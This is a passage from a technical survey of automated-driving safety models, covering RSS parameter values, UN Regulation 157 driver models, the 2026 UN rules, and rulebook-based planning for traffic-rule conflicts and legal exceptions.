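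Certad and colleagues looked for suitable parameter values in almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, which show 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their software treats each car in turn as the automated one, finds the situations that match a scenario, and takes the most extreme value as the bound.

This method can produce dangerous values. In the 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 metres per second squared, evidently because none of those vehicles made an emergency stop during the three hours of recordings. If engineers used this figure as $b_{\max}$, the formula would use a stopping distance of 48 metres for a front car travelling at 50 km/h, although a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12. With the other illustrative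 values unchanged, the required following distance would fall from 25 metres to zero. The recordings also gave a maximum sideways speed of zero for cyclists beside a car, based on 73 cases, but cyclists swerve around potholes.

Certad and colleagues warn that their figures for pedestrians walking ahead of a car may not be representative, because they found only three cases. The same caution should apply to any bound that depends on rare events. More recordings would help, and engineers can also start from the physical limits of tyres and brakes when setting braking bounds.

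*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other road users, infers braking limits and other RSS parameters from their past motion. This may improve predictions, but a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, does contain numbers. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive without constant supervision but need a driver who can take over. At first it applied only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h and without lane changes. It mainly specifies which crashes a car must be able to avoid and lets the manufacturer decide how the car drives. Mattas and colleagues prefer this approach because arbitrary rules about how to drive could force manufacturers into poor designs.

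One of its two models applies when a slower car cuts in. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever:

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

TTC is the time to collision in seconds if neither car changes speed, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes that the automated car needs 0.35 seconds to begin braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it is driving at 60 km/h and the other car moves in at 10 km/h, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. With the RSS values of Mattas and colleagues, the safe distance is about 43 metres. More than half of the difference comes from the slower response that these values assume, during which the automated car may still accelerate. The rest is because RSS allows for the other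 car braking to a stop, while the UN formula assumes that it will keep moving.

The other model simulates a "competent and careful" human driver. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has clearly drifted from its usual position in the lane, takes 0.75 seconds to react, and reaches full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared 0.6 seconds later. The driver doesn't brake hard while the time to collision is above 2 seconds. The automated car must avoid any crash that this driver would avoid.

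Mattas and colleagues compared both models with RSS and with their own Fuzzy Safety Model, which calculates two distances, one that is enough if the car brakes comfortably and a shorter one that is enough only if it brakes as hard as it can. The simulated car can begin braking gently before there is an emergency, and it brakes harder as the gap shrinks from the longer distance towards the shorter one.

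They ran the models on the highD motorway recordings, starting with the 99 most severe cut-ins. There were no crashes in the recordings, so a good model should classify all 99 as avoidable. They then took 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where no model should need to brake for the other vehicle.

| Model | Severe cut-ins wrongly classified as unavoidable | Pairs in which the model braked unnecessarily |
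|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula in Regulation 157 | 14 of 99 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver in Regulation 157 | 9 of 99 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 of 99 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 of 99 | 15,782 |

In every case that the regulation's models wrongly classified as unavoidable, the real driver had seen the cut-in coming, slowed down early and avoided the crash without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. This is good evidence that the original models demanded less than careful drivers can do. It is weaker evidence for the Fuzzy Safety Model, because its designers ran the test and because a model that classified everything as avoidable would also have made no errors on the 99 cut-ins. Mattas and colleagues report that they successfully proposed their model for an amendment to the regulation. A list from the Council of the EU (2026) includes Regulation 157 among the many regulations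 up for amendment in June 2026.

### The UN rules of 2026 and the UK standard

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An earlier draft required a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the adopted rules require systems to match or exceed a competent human driver.

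Regulation 157 turned almost the same words into reaction times and braking rates, but the new rules take a different approach. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that they rely less on strict tests with pass/fail criteria than on three other things:

- the manufacturer's system for managing safety;
- its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough;
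- monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road.

A manufacturer that uses RSS would probably have to justify its own parameter values to an approval authority, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set those values.

The definition of a road user is not fully settled either. The draft described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but its definition of "other road user" did not include animals. In May 2026, an advocacy group proposed adding them, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

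UN News expected the UN rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but countries can object to the new regulation or decline to apply it, according to a United Nations notification (2026). In September 2026, a UN working group was still discussing a guidance document on how to interpret the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

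The UK also describes its standard in words. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to draw up safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard covers situations that nobody listed in advance, such as fog, where a careful driver slows down but a model with a fixed reaction time doesn't. However, experts may disagree about what a careful driver would have done, whereas an engineer can test a car against a reaction time of 0.75 seconds before it goes on sale. The planner still needs numbers, so the manufacturer has to choose them and show that the car drives carefully enough with them.

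### Unknown brakes and slippery roads

The safety engineer Philip Koopman and colleagues have objected that even well-chosen RSS parameter values can be wrong for a particular car on a particular day. Worn tyres, hot brakes, a heavy load or a slope can change how quickly a car stops, and the automated car can't inspect the tyres of the car ahead.

Ice shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose the automated car and the car in front are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and neither can brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. With the illustrative response time and acceleration, the formula requires only about 26 metres, less than the 43 metres in the earlier example, because the front car will also slide a long way. If the front car is on a gritted stretch and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, while the automated car is still limited to 2, the required distance rises to 76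 metres. If the front car can brake at 8, it rises to 101 metres. The difference in grip between the two cars therefore matters more than how slippery the road is overall, and it is harder to measure.

The model proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows different parameter values for different road conditions, and later work such as *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* develops this idea. But the car must detect ice before it needs to brake. Developers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather, though this makes the service less useful.

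### Errors and delays in perception

The RSS formula takes measured speeds and distances as inputs. If the front car is travelling at 19 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the calculated safe distance in the main example is 2.4 metres too short. An extension called PURSS addresses this perceptual uncertainty. The simplest remedy is to use the worst values consistent with the measurements, here 19 metres per second for the front car. This margin does not help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian at all, which is why Mobileye's argument also depends on several independent sensing systems.

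Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) point out in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that RSS allows a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it knows all speeds and positions instantly when it checks for danger. They argue informally that, in a version of the model where each car receives slightly old data, cars can crash even if they all follow the rules.

An engineer could count the sensing delay as part of the response time ρ. Adding 0.2 seconds to ρ increases the safe distance in the main example from 43 to 51 metres. For one car following another, this seems to restore the original argument, because the rear car still starts to brake within ρ of the moment the danger began. Roohi and colleagues would not accept this without a formal proof. They reviewed nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the problem.

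Delays also affect responsibility, because two cars may register the start of the danger at different times. Suppose a car cuts in, and the distance along the lane becomes unsafe 0.1 seconds before the sideways distance does. RSS then requires the car cutting in to stop moving sideways. But if its measurement of the distance along the lane arrives 0.2 seconds late, it registers the two events in the opposite order and carries on, relying on the car behind to brake. The car behind registers the correct order and relies on the other car to stop cutting in, so both follow the rule according to their own data.

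Roohi and colleagues leave open whether every crash still has a responsible party once the model includes such delays. Accurate recordings could help reconstruct the true order of events after a crash, and the new UN rules require cars to store safety-relevant data. This may settle who was responsible, but it would not prevent the crash.

### Braking late and hard

RSS requires no response until a distance becomes unsafe, and then requires firm braking. Human drivers often act earlier and more gently. In the test with vehicles in neighbouring lanes, the simulated car braked far less often under RSS than under the Fuzzy Safety Model, but much harder. In one case it slowed by 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Mattas and colleagues argue that such braking would surprise the drivers behind and could disrupt traffic.

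In some simulated cut-ins, the braking that RSS required caused the crash. The other car was just ahead in the next lane, moving much more slowly and drifting over gradually. If the automated car had kept its speed, it would have passed before the other car entered its lane.

Both results overstate the problem. The simulated car kept a constant speed unless the safety model made it brake, so it had no ordinary planner to slow it gently in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend RSS as a limit that a planner designed for a comfortable ride rarely reaches. Mattas and colleagues also made the car brake whenever stopping its own sideways movement was not enough to restore a safe distance. The basic lateral response doesn't include this rule, so the crashes may reflect their implementation rather than RSS itself.

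The objection still matters for designs in which only RSS reacts to a cut-in. The RSS+ extension is meant to reduce risk before the threshold is reached. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* summarises work by Chai and colleagues, who divide the distance between vehicles into three zones instead of two to make the model more efficient as well as safe. Acting earlier can cause unnecessary reactions. The Fuzzy Safety Model produced 15,782 of them, although most were mild.

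### Safe but stuck

The RSS proof doesn't guarantee that a car will reach its destination, or even the hard shoulder when it has a fault. For example, if a car waiting at a stop sign requires a gap of 2.7 seconds and the gaps in the main-road traffic are always 2.3 seconds, it will never pull out, but it still complies with RSS.

Roohi and colleagues treat this as a separate property that needs its own proof. At minimum, they require that cars be able to follow the rules. A stronger version also requires that every car keeps advancing along the road and that there are always times when all cars are moving. They argue that no formal method can determine exactly which such requirements are right, so engineers have to rely on experience or simulation. They also criticised an early version of RSS in which a car that had stopped for danger could never move again. In the version described here,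 the car may start again once the distance is safe.

Goal-aware RSS, a later extension, aims to guarantee that the car reaches a goal as well as avoids collisions. For a car with a fault, the goal could be to stop on the hard shoulder. The car needs a safe sequence of steps for the whole manoeuvre, since braking behind the nearest vehicle might leave it stationary in a traffic lane. Other drivers can still block it by never leaving a gap, so guaranteeing that it reaches the goal requires more assumptions about them than guaranteeing that it avoids collisions.

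### Crash scenarios and deployed cars

Mobileye has applied RSS to NHTSA's pre-crash scenarios, which are typical situations just before a crash, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents RSS as a "useful starting point" for a debate among companies, regulators and the public, a more modest claim than a guarantee of safety. Applying the definitions to a scenario can show which car should have braked and which would be responsible. This tests whether the rules agree with common sense, but not whether a real car would have detected the danger in time or braked as hard as assumed. The scenarios are also based on crashes between human drivers, so they may not include new kinds of crash that automated cars may cause.

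There is little public evidence about RSS in deployed cars beyond Mobileye's statement that its vehicles use it. Intel's open library lets outsiders examine and run an implementation, but it doesn't reveal the parameter values used in any car on the road. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a variant for ordinary cars that would intervene mildly when a human driver gets too close, and that drivers could switch off. Other companies have developed alternatives. Mattas and colleagues note, for example, that the chip maker Nvidia has proposed a "safety force field" and verified it in simulation.

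The independent studies described here test the formulas in simulation or on recordings of human drivers, and none measures how RSS performs in a Mobileye product. To measure this, outsiders would need the parameter values in use, a record of how often RSS overrode the planner, and details of what happened after each override. Without such data, they could not tell whether a good safety record was due to RSS or to better sensors, a cautious planner or easy routes.

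## Planning when traffic rules conflict or allow exceptions

An automated car on a narrow street comes up behind a double-parked delivery truck and can't pass it without crossing a solid centre line. If engineers have made "do not cross a solid line" and "keep enough clearance from parked vehicles" hard constraints, every remaining trajectory stops behind the truck, so the car waits until the truck leaves. If they also added "do not obstruct traffic" as a hard constraint, stopping would break a rule too, and the planner would have no valid trajectory.

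A human driver behind a stopped truck would usually wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and drive round it. To let a planner do this, engineers can rank the rules so that the car breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one. They can also write the law's exceptions into the rules, in which case passing the truck may not break any rule.

The planner itself causes some conflicts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can obey every rule until a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car that pulls up right behind a stopped truck may not have room to steer around it with enough clearance.

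### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order that determines which rules a car may break to obey others. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score:

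$$r:\Xi\to\mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$$

Censi and colleagues score each outcome by how badly it violates a rule, with zero meaning that the car kept the rule. An outcome includes the movements of the automated car and of everyone around it. If every trajectory that exceeded a 45 km/h speed limit scored 1, a car that had to speed up briefly could not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues therefore prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as much as possible.

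No outcome counts as infeasible in this framework, so the planner always has a least bad option, even for the half-hidden stop sign from the first section, which a car at 50 km/h detects only 15 metres before the line. Suppose the score for the stop-sign rule is the car's speed at the line. If this rule ranks above comfort, the planner brakes at about 6.4 metres per second squared and stops in time. If a rule against braking harder than 4 metres per second squared ranks above the stop-sign rule, perhaps to protect the car behind, the automated car crosses the line at about 31 km/h, the lowest speed possible within that braking limit.

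*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists three possible relations between two rules in a rulebook: one has priority over the other, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable, meaning nobody has ranked them against each other. Unlike a total order, which ranks every rule above or below every other, a partial order leaves some pairs unranked.

Minimum-violation planning is the search for the trajectory that violates the rules least, given their priorities.

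### Comparing trajectories rule by rule

With a total order, the planner can compare a set of candidate trajectories as follows:

1. Calculate each candidate's violation score for every rule.
2. Take the highest-priority rule, keep the candidates with the lowest score and discard the others.
3. Repeat this with the next rule and the remaining candidates.
4. Stop when only one candidate is left. If several remain after the last rule, they are equally good.

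Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words in the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on. If $r_1$ is the most important rule, trajectory τ beats trajectory τ′ when there is some rule $r_k$ for which:

$$r_i(\tau)=r_i(\tau')\ \text{for all } i<k,\quad\text{and}\quad r_k(\tau)<r_k(\tau')$$

Suppose a car is approaching in the opposite lane when the automated car reaches the truck. The planner considers three candidates. In A, the automated car waits 60 seconds for the truck to leave. In B, it immediately drives between the truck and the oncoming car, with half a metre less than the required clearance. In C, it waits 8 seconds for the oncoming car to pass, then drives round the truck with full clearance. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column gives a weighted sum that adds 10 per metre of missing clearance, 0.5 per metre driven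 over the line and 1 per second of delay.

| Candidate | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for the truck | 0 m | 0 m | 60 s | 60 |
| B: go now | 0.5 m | 12 m | 0 s | 11 |
| C: wait, then go | 0 m | 14 m | 8 s | 15 |

If the order is clearance, line, delay, the first rule eliminates B. A and C tie on clearance, and A wins on the second rule because it never crosses the line. If the order is clearance, delay, line, the first rule again eliminates B, but C beats A because its delay is 8 seconds rather than 60. The weighted sum selects B, which both of these orders eliminate at the first step.

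B has the lowest total penalty because its small clearance violation adds only 5, which is less than the value of the time it saves. If engineers raise the clearance weight above 18, C has the lowest total. If they leave the clearance weight at 10 and raise the line weight above about 4.6, A does. But if the truck then stays for ten minutes instead of one, A's total penalty rises to 600 and the planner switches back to B. If the planner instead ranked clearance first, the line second and delay third, the car would wait the full ten minutes, or however long the truck stayed.

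Candidate trajectories cover only a few seconds, so the planner can't use them to predict how long the truck will stay. Other software has to estimate the delay, for example from whether the truck's driver is still unloading. If the choice between candidates depends on delay, a wrong estimate can change which one the planner chooses.

A partial order of rules may not identify a single best trajectory. Censi and colleagues define one trajectory as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better. Suppose clearance ranks above both the line and delay, but those two are not ranked against each other. A and C then both beat B, but neither beats the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator can settle the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to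 choose a trajectory, so developers add priorities until every pair of rules is ranked.

### Who should choose the order?

The three rules can be ranked in six ways, of which three select A, two select B and one selects C. Nothing else changes, so the order alone determines whether everyone behind the truck waits for a minute or the automated car drives on the wrong side of a solid line. Measurement can't determine the correct order, because it depends on how much clearance, lane discipline and time should matter. An engineer who sets the order in a configuration file is therefore making a normative decision.

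Choosing weights involves the same kind of decision. In the example, a metre of clearance is worth 10 seconds, so the planner will pass half a metre too close to the truck to save more than 5 seconds, a trade-off few people would defend if asked directly.

Researchers rank rules in different orders. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third, so the best trajectory passes the vehicle and returns to the lane. In their larger tests, they rank twelve rules, with staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. Under that order, a car that could stop safely behind the vehicle would apparently have to stay there. If it had to either leave its lane or enter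 an intersection in front of a car with priority, it would enter the intersection, as long as it kept the higher-ranked safety distances.

Censi and colleagues tested two priority orders for the rules on passing a stationary vehicle, using the planner from nuTonomy's research car. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed within the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When clearance ranked higher, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

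They also tested a crash that the car could not avoid. They fed the planner false detections of two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. This priority protects the company from blame, but the car crashes at a higher speed.

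Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate. Manufacturers could then choose the lower-ranked priorities. This division is sensible, but regulators would also have to specify how to measure each violation. For example, B and C would tie on the line rule if it were scored by the number of crossings instead of the distance driven over the line.

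Censi and colleagues define three ways to extend a rulebook without reversing any of its existing strict preferences between trajectories. Developers can rank two rules that were unranked, merge equivalent rules into one, or add a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add local detail. But a new rule near the top can reverse earlier decisions, so developers would have to retest the car's behaviour. In 2019, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

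### Exceptions written into law

The truck may present no conflict. Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white line on their side of the centre, but it allows them to cross to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary and if the road is clear. Many US states have a similar exception for obstructions.

With this exception in the line rule, C's score for the line falls from 14 to zero, because the car crosses after the oncoming car has gone. B still scores 12, because the road is not clear when the car sets off. Under the order clearance, line, delay, A and C now tie on the first two rules, and C ranks first because it has less delay. The weighted sum for C falls to 8, below the 11 for B. C is therefore selected under both orders from the earlier comparison and under the weighted sum. Engineers should check whether a conflict is in the law itself or only in their version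 of it before they debate priorities.

The simplest way to encode an exception is to include it in the temporal-logic formula:

$$G\big(\text{cross}\Rightarrow(\text{stationary}\wedge\text{clear})\big)$$

Under this formula, the car may cross the solid line only when it is passing a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. The formula works for one exception, but the law has many, and engineers have to rewrite the formula for each new one. For example, the same Highway Code rule also lets drivers cross the line to enter a side road or to overtake a slow cyclist.

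Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It adds operators for what a driver must do (O), may do (P) and must not do (F). They are connected, since a forbidden act is one that the driver is obliged not to do:

$$F\,p = O\,\neg p,\qquad P\,p=\neg O\,\neg p$$

These operators separate what the car should do from what it does. The statement "the car must not cross, and it is crossing" describes a violation without contradicting itself. Engineers can then add duties that apply after a violation, such as returning to the lane as soon as possible. An ordinary temporal formula is false once the car has broken the rule, and it doesn't specify what the car should do next.

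Deontic logic alone doesn't handle exceptions well. If one rule forbids crossing and another permits it, the two conclusions contradict each other. Defeasible logic, which the researchers who modelled Queensland's overtaking rules used, resolves this by letting one rule override another. For the truck, engineers could write:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho_1&:\ \text{solid line}\Rightarrow F\,\text{cross}\\
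\rho_2&:\ \text{solid line}\wedge\text{stationary}\wedge\text{clear}\Rightarrow P\,\text{cross}\\
&\ \ \rho_2>\rho_1
\end{aligned}$$

The software first checks which rules have all their conditions met. If only $\rho_1$'s conditions are met, crossing is forbidden. If both rules' conditions are met, their conclusions conflict, and the last line gives $\rho_2$ precedence, so the car may cross. If a bus hides the oncoming lane, the software can't establish that the road is clear, so crossing remains forbidden. Without editing these two rules, engineers can add a third that overrides $\rho_2$ when a police officer signals the car to stay put.

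Defeasible logic and rulebooks both use priorities, but with different legal results. In defeasible logic, an exception that overrides a ban stops the ban from applying, so the car acts lawfully. If a rulebook ranks avoiding delay above not crossing the solid line, the line rule still applies, and a car that crosses to avoid delay breaks it. A manufacturer can cite a statutory exception in court, but its own priority order is not a defence.

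Someone also has to define "clear" in numbers. If the automated car drives 14 metres in the opposite lane at 5 metres per second, it is there for 2.8 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 39 metres in that time, so when the automated car crosses the line, the oncoming car must be at least 39 metres, plus a safety margin, from the point where the automated car will return to its lane.

Manas and colleagues describe a framework by Manas and Paschke that organises a rule as a base with layers of exceptions. In their example, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows a vehicle to cross with caution to pass a stalled one. A runtime monitor can use these layers to distinguish justified crossings from unjustified ones and record the reason, which could help investigators after a crash.

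### When no exception applies

Sometimes obeying the law would cause harm, and the law contains no suitable exception. For example, a car may have to swerve over a solid line to avoid a child who has run into the road. Human drivers can rely on the doctrine of necessity, a legal defence for people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm. According to Manas and colleagues, some researchers have tried to encode this principle so that a car can choose the lesser violation when every option is unlawful. Necessity probably wouldn't help a car behind a double-parked truck, because a minute's delay is not a serious harm.

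One early design from this research is the "ethical controller" by Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues, which Manas and colleagues summarise. It encodes legal principles such as yielding in the software that controls the car's movements, and overrides the ordinary plan when it detects a legal or ethical violation.

In a 2018 public consultation on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a car should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. A human driver who mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through can usually count on the police to be reasonable, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance for every car it sells, and deciding to allow it looks much more like a policy of breaking the law.

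Halder and colleagues add a safeguard for deliberate violations. In their design, the car first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule, then may try to repair one that fails, and uses minimum-violation planning only if neither works. A remote operator or an automatic checking system should then approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This procedure is reasonable for the truck, since the car can wait for an answer. But there is no time to ask before swerving to avoid a child, so developers would need to have approved that kind of manoeuvre in advance.

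### Priority orders and human judgement

If the order is a normative decision, researchers can examine it by asking people which trajectories they prefer. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, includes such a test, based on the Reasonable Crowd dataset. The dataset contains 92 driving scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, and records which of two trajectories people preferred. For each pair, the test checks whether the benchmark's rulebook ranks the same trajectory higher.

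The rulebook disagreed with the human preference in about 20% of cases. The developers attribute much of this to disagreement among people, because the median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. On these figures, the rulebook matched the majority view almost as often as a typical annotator did, even though the developers wrote its rules without using the dataset.

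When they tuned the priority order separately for each scenario, agreement improved, and they conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is plausible, since someone might accept a car crossing a solid line to pass a truck on an empty street but not outside a school. However, some improvement was to be expected, because an order tuned to one scenario can fit its answers more closely than one that has to serve all 92. The finding also creates a practical problem, because a regulator can publish and defend one order much more easily than dozens.

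Such surveys can reveal an order that most people would find strange, but they can't establish that an order is lawful or fair, especially to people who are rarely surveyed. For example, most drivers might well prefer a car that saves them time by passing close to cyclists.

### Small differences and strict orders

Under a strict order, a tiny difference on an important rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. If the order is clearance, then delay, then line, and C in the truck example falls 1 millimetre short of the required clearance, A now beats C on clearance. The car then waits a full minute because of a difference too small for its sensors to measure reliably.

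To reduce this sensitivity, Halder and colleagues group each rule's violations into bands and compare only the bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can then count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. But their lowest band contains only exact compliance, so a trajectory that misses the required clearance by 1 millimetre would still rank below one that meets it. To avoid this, engineers would have to build a tolerance into the clearance rule. Bands can also reverse the ranking of two trajectories. If both fall into the same band for an important rule, a less important rule decides between them, so the one that is slightly worse on the important rule can rank higher.

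Bands have another benefit, because they let the planner combine all the rules in a single number. Each rule gets its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, collision needs one digit, progress three and lane keeping two. A trajectory with the scores 0, 1 and 1 gets the value:

$$0\cdot 2^5+1\cdot 2^2+1=5$$

A trajectory that stays in its lane but makes little progress has scores of 0, 5 and 0, which combine to 20. One that collides has scores of 1, 4 and 0, which combine to 48. Scores on lower-priority rules can never add up to one step on a higher-priority rule, so the best trajectory in the priority order always has the smallest combined score. An ordinary optimiser can search for it.

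*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a similar idea with rewards. The reward for keeping a rule grows exponentially with its priority and exceeds the rewards for all lower rules combined. Both methods are weighted sums, but their weights reproduce a strict order, so keeping lower rules cannot make up for breaking a higher one.

The planner's choice also depends on how engineers measure a violation. If two trajectories pass the truck and go equally far over the line, but only one returns to its lane afterwards, a robustness measure based only on the largest distance over the line gives both the same score. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. In a simulated intersection, a car using a measure based on time alone left the road to let an ambulance pass and never returned to its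 lane, whereas with the combined measure it returned quickly.

They tested their planner on 1,750 simulated scenarios and compared it with the standard method, which optimises one rule after another and fixes each result before moving to the next. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for the standard method. The standard method also found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios, partly because their implementation of it tried random trajectories and discarded every one that did not match the earlier results. Where both methods succeeded, the solutions were almost equally good. Fan and colleagues want a car to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, so a planner that takes 0.38 seconds would still need a faster safety layer to handle emergencies.

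### Strict orders or weighted costs?

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) compared strict orders with weighted sums, using a rulebook of 25 rules with safety first, law second and comfort third. They ran 16 scenarios five times each in simulated traffic that reacted to the car. They work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck.

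The strict planner did better than a planner that gave all rules equal weight in 12 of the 16 scenarios and worse in four. The equal-weight planner typically overlapped with another vehicle in seven scenarios. The strict planner eliminated the overlap in six of these and greatly reduced it in the seventh, but introduced a small overlap in another scenario. It also gave a rougher ride, with a median increase of almost 600% in comfort violations. A planner with conventional weights of 1,000, 100 and 10 for the three levels did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, one fewer than needed for a statistically significant result.

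Hajieghrary and colleagues judged the planners by comparing their violations in the same priority order that the strict planner follows. The result is therefore good evidence that the strict planner does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that their order is right. They also stress that the results come from a research prototype in one simulator.

They mainly asked whether fixed weights can reproduce a strict order exactly, and proved that the answer depends on the shape of the penalty. Suitable finite weights can exist if the penalty grows in proportion to the violation. When the penalty grows with the square of the violation, like the stop-sign penalty $wv^2$ from the first section, no finite weight is enough if keeping the rule makes the planner do worse on its other aims. The proof covers convex problems, in which any mixture of two possible trajectories is also possible.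 The choice between waiting behind a truck and passing it is not convex, so the planner has to make that choice separately.

Even weights that match the strict order at one moment may not match it the next. No single set of weights matched the order at every sampled moment in any of 14 types of scenario. In one drive behind a slow vehicle, 82 sets of weights matched the order at one moment, but only 9 of them still did a tenth of a second later. Engineers who tune weights until the car behaves well in a few test scenes therefore can't assume that the weights will preserve the intended priorities elsewhere.

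Strict planning is slow because the planner solves one optimisation problem for each priority level and another for performance. In a second experiment, the strict planner took a median of 10.85 seconds per step, while a planner using a weighted sum took 1.14 seconds. Both times are far above the target of 0.1 seconds, although neither program had been optimised for speed.

Hajieghrary and colleagues also tried a mixed design that normally uses a weighted sum and switches to the strict order when a monitor flags that the weights may no longer match that order. This planner did better than the strict one in 9 of 11 scenarios, tied in one and did worse in one. They treat the result as exploratory, but it is plausible because a strict planner makes the best choice at each moment without accounting for later consequences. A car that avoids crossing a line slightly now may have to cross it much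 further in a few seconds. The monitor is not yet reliable, as it detected only 55% of the cases in which the weights had stopped matching the order.

The case for a strict order is strong for collisions and other serious harms. A planner shouldn't accept even a small risk to a pedestrian in order to save time, but a weighted sum allows this unless its weights are extreme. A strict order is also easier for a regulator to read than a list of weights. It works badly for minor rules, where people accept trade-offs and a difference of a few centimetres shouldn't decide the outcome. Rulebooks allow both approaches, because developers can put several minor rules on the same level and combine them in a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues did this for a lane change near an intersection. The planner could trade distance from the intersection against the sharpness of the manoeuvre, while getting past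 a stationary vehicle ranked above both.

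## Driving customs that the traffic code leaves out or forbids

Drivers also rely on customs, which a ranking of legal rules doesn't capture. Some customs fill gaps in the law, such as letting a car in from a side street when the law doesn't require it. Others are illegal, such as driving slightly above the speed limit because everyone else does. Engineers can encode both kinds with the same techniques.

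Drivers at a four-way stop need customs that the traffic code leaves out. Many US states give priority to the car on the right when two cars arrive together. That rule doesn't help when four cars arrive at once, because each has another on its right, or when each driver thinks the other got there first. Even when two cars clearly tie, drivers don't always yield to the one on the right, and the more assertive driver usually goes first, as reporter Katherine Bindley explains in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

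A driving courtesy in one country can be a legal requirement in another. German law, for example, requires drivers to take turns merging where a lane ends, which drivers elsewhere may do out of politeness.

### Four ways to encode a custom

The simplest way is a parameter that engineers set by hand. To let a car keep up with speeding traffic, they could define its target speed as:

$$v_{\text{target}}=\min(v_{\text{traffic}},\;v_{\text{limit}}+\delta)$$

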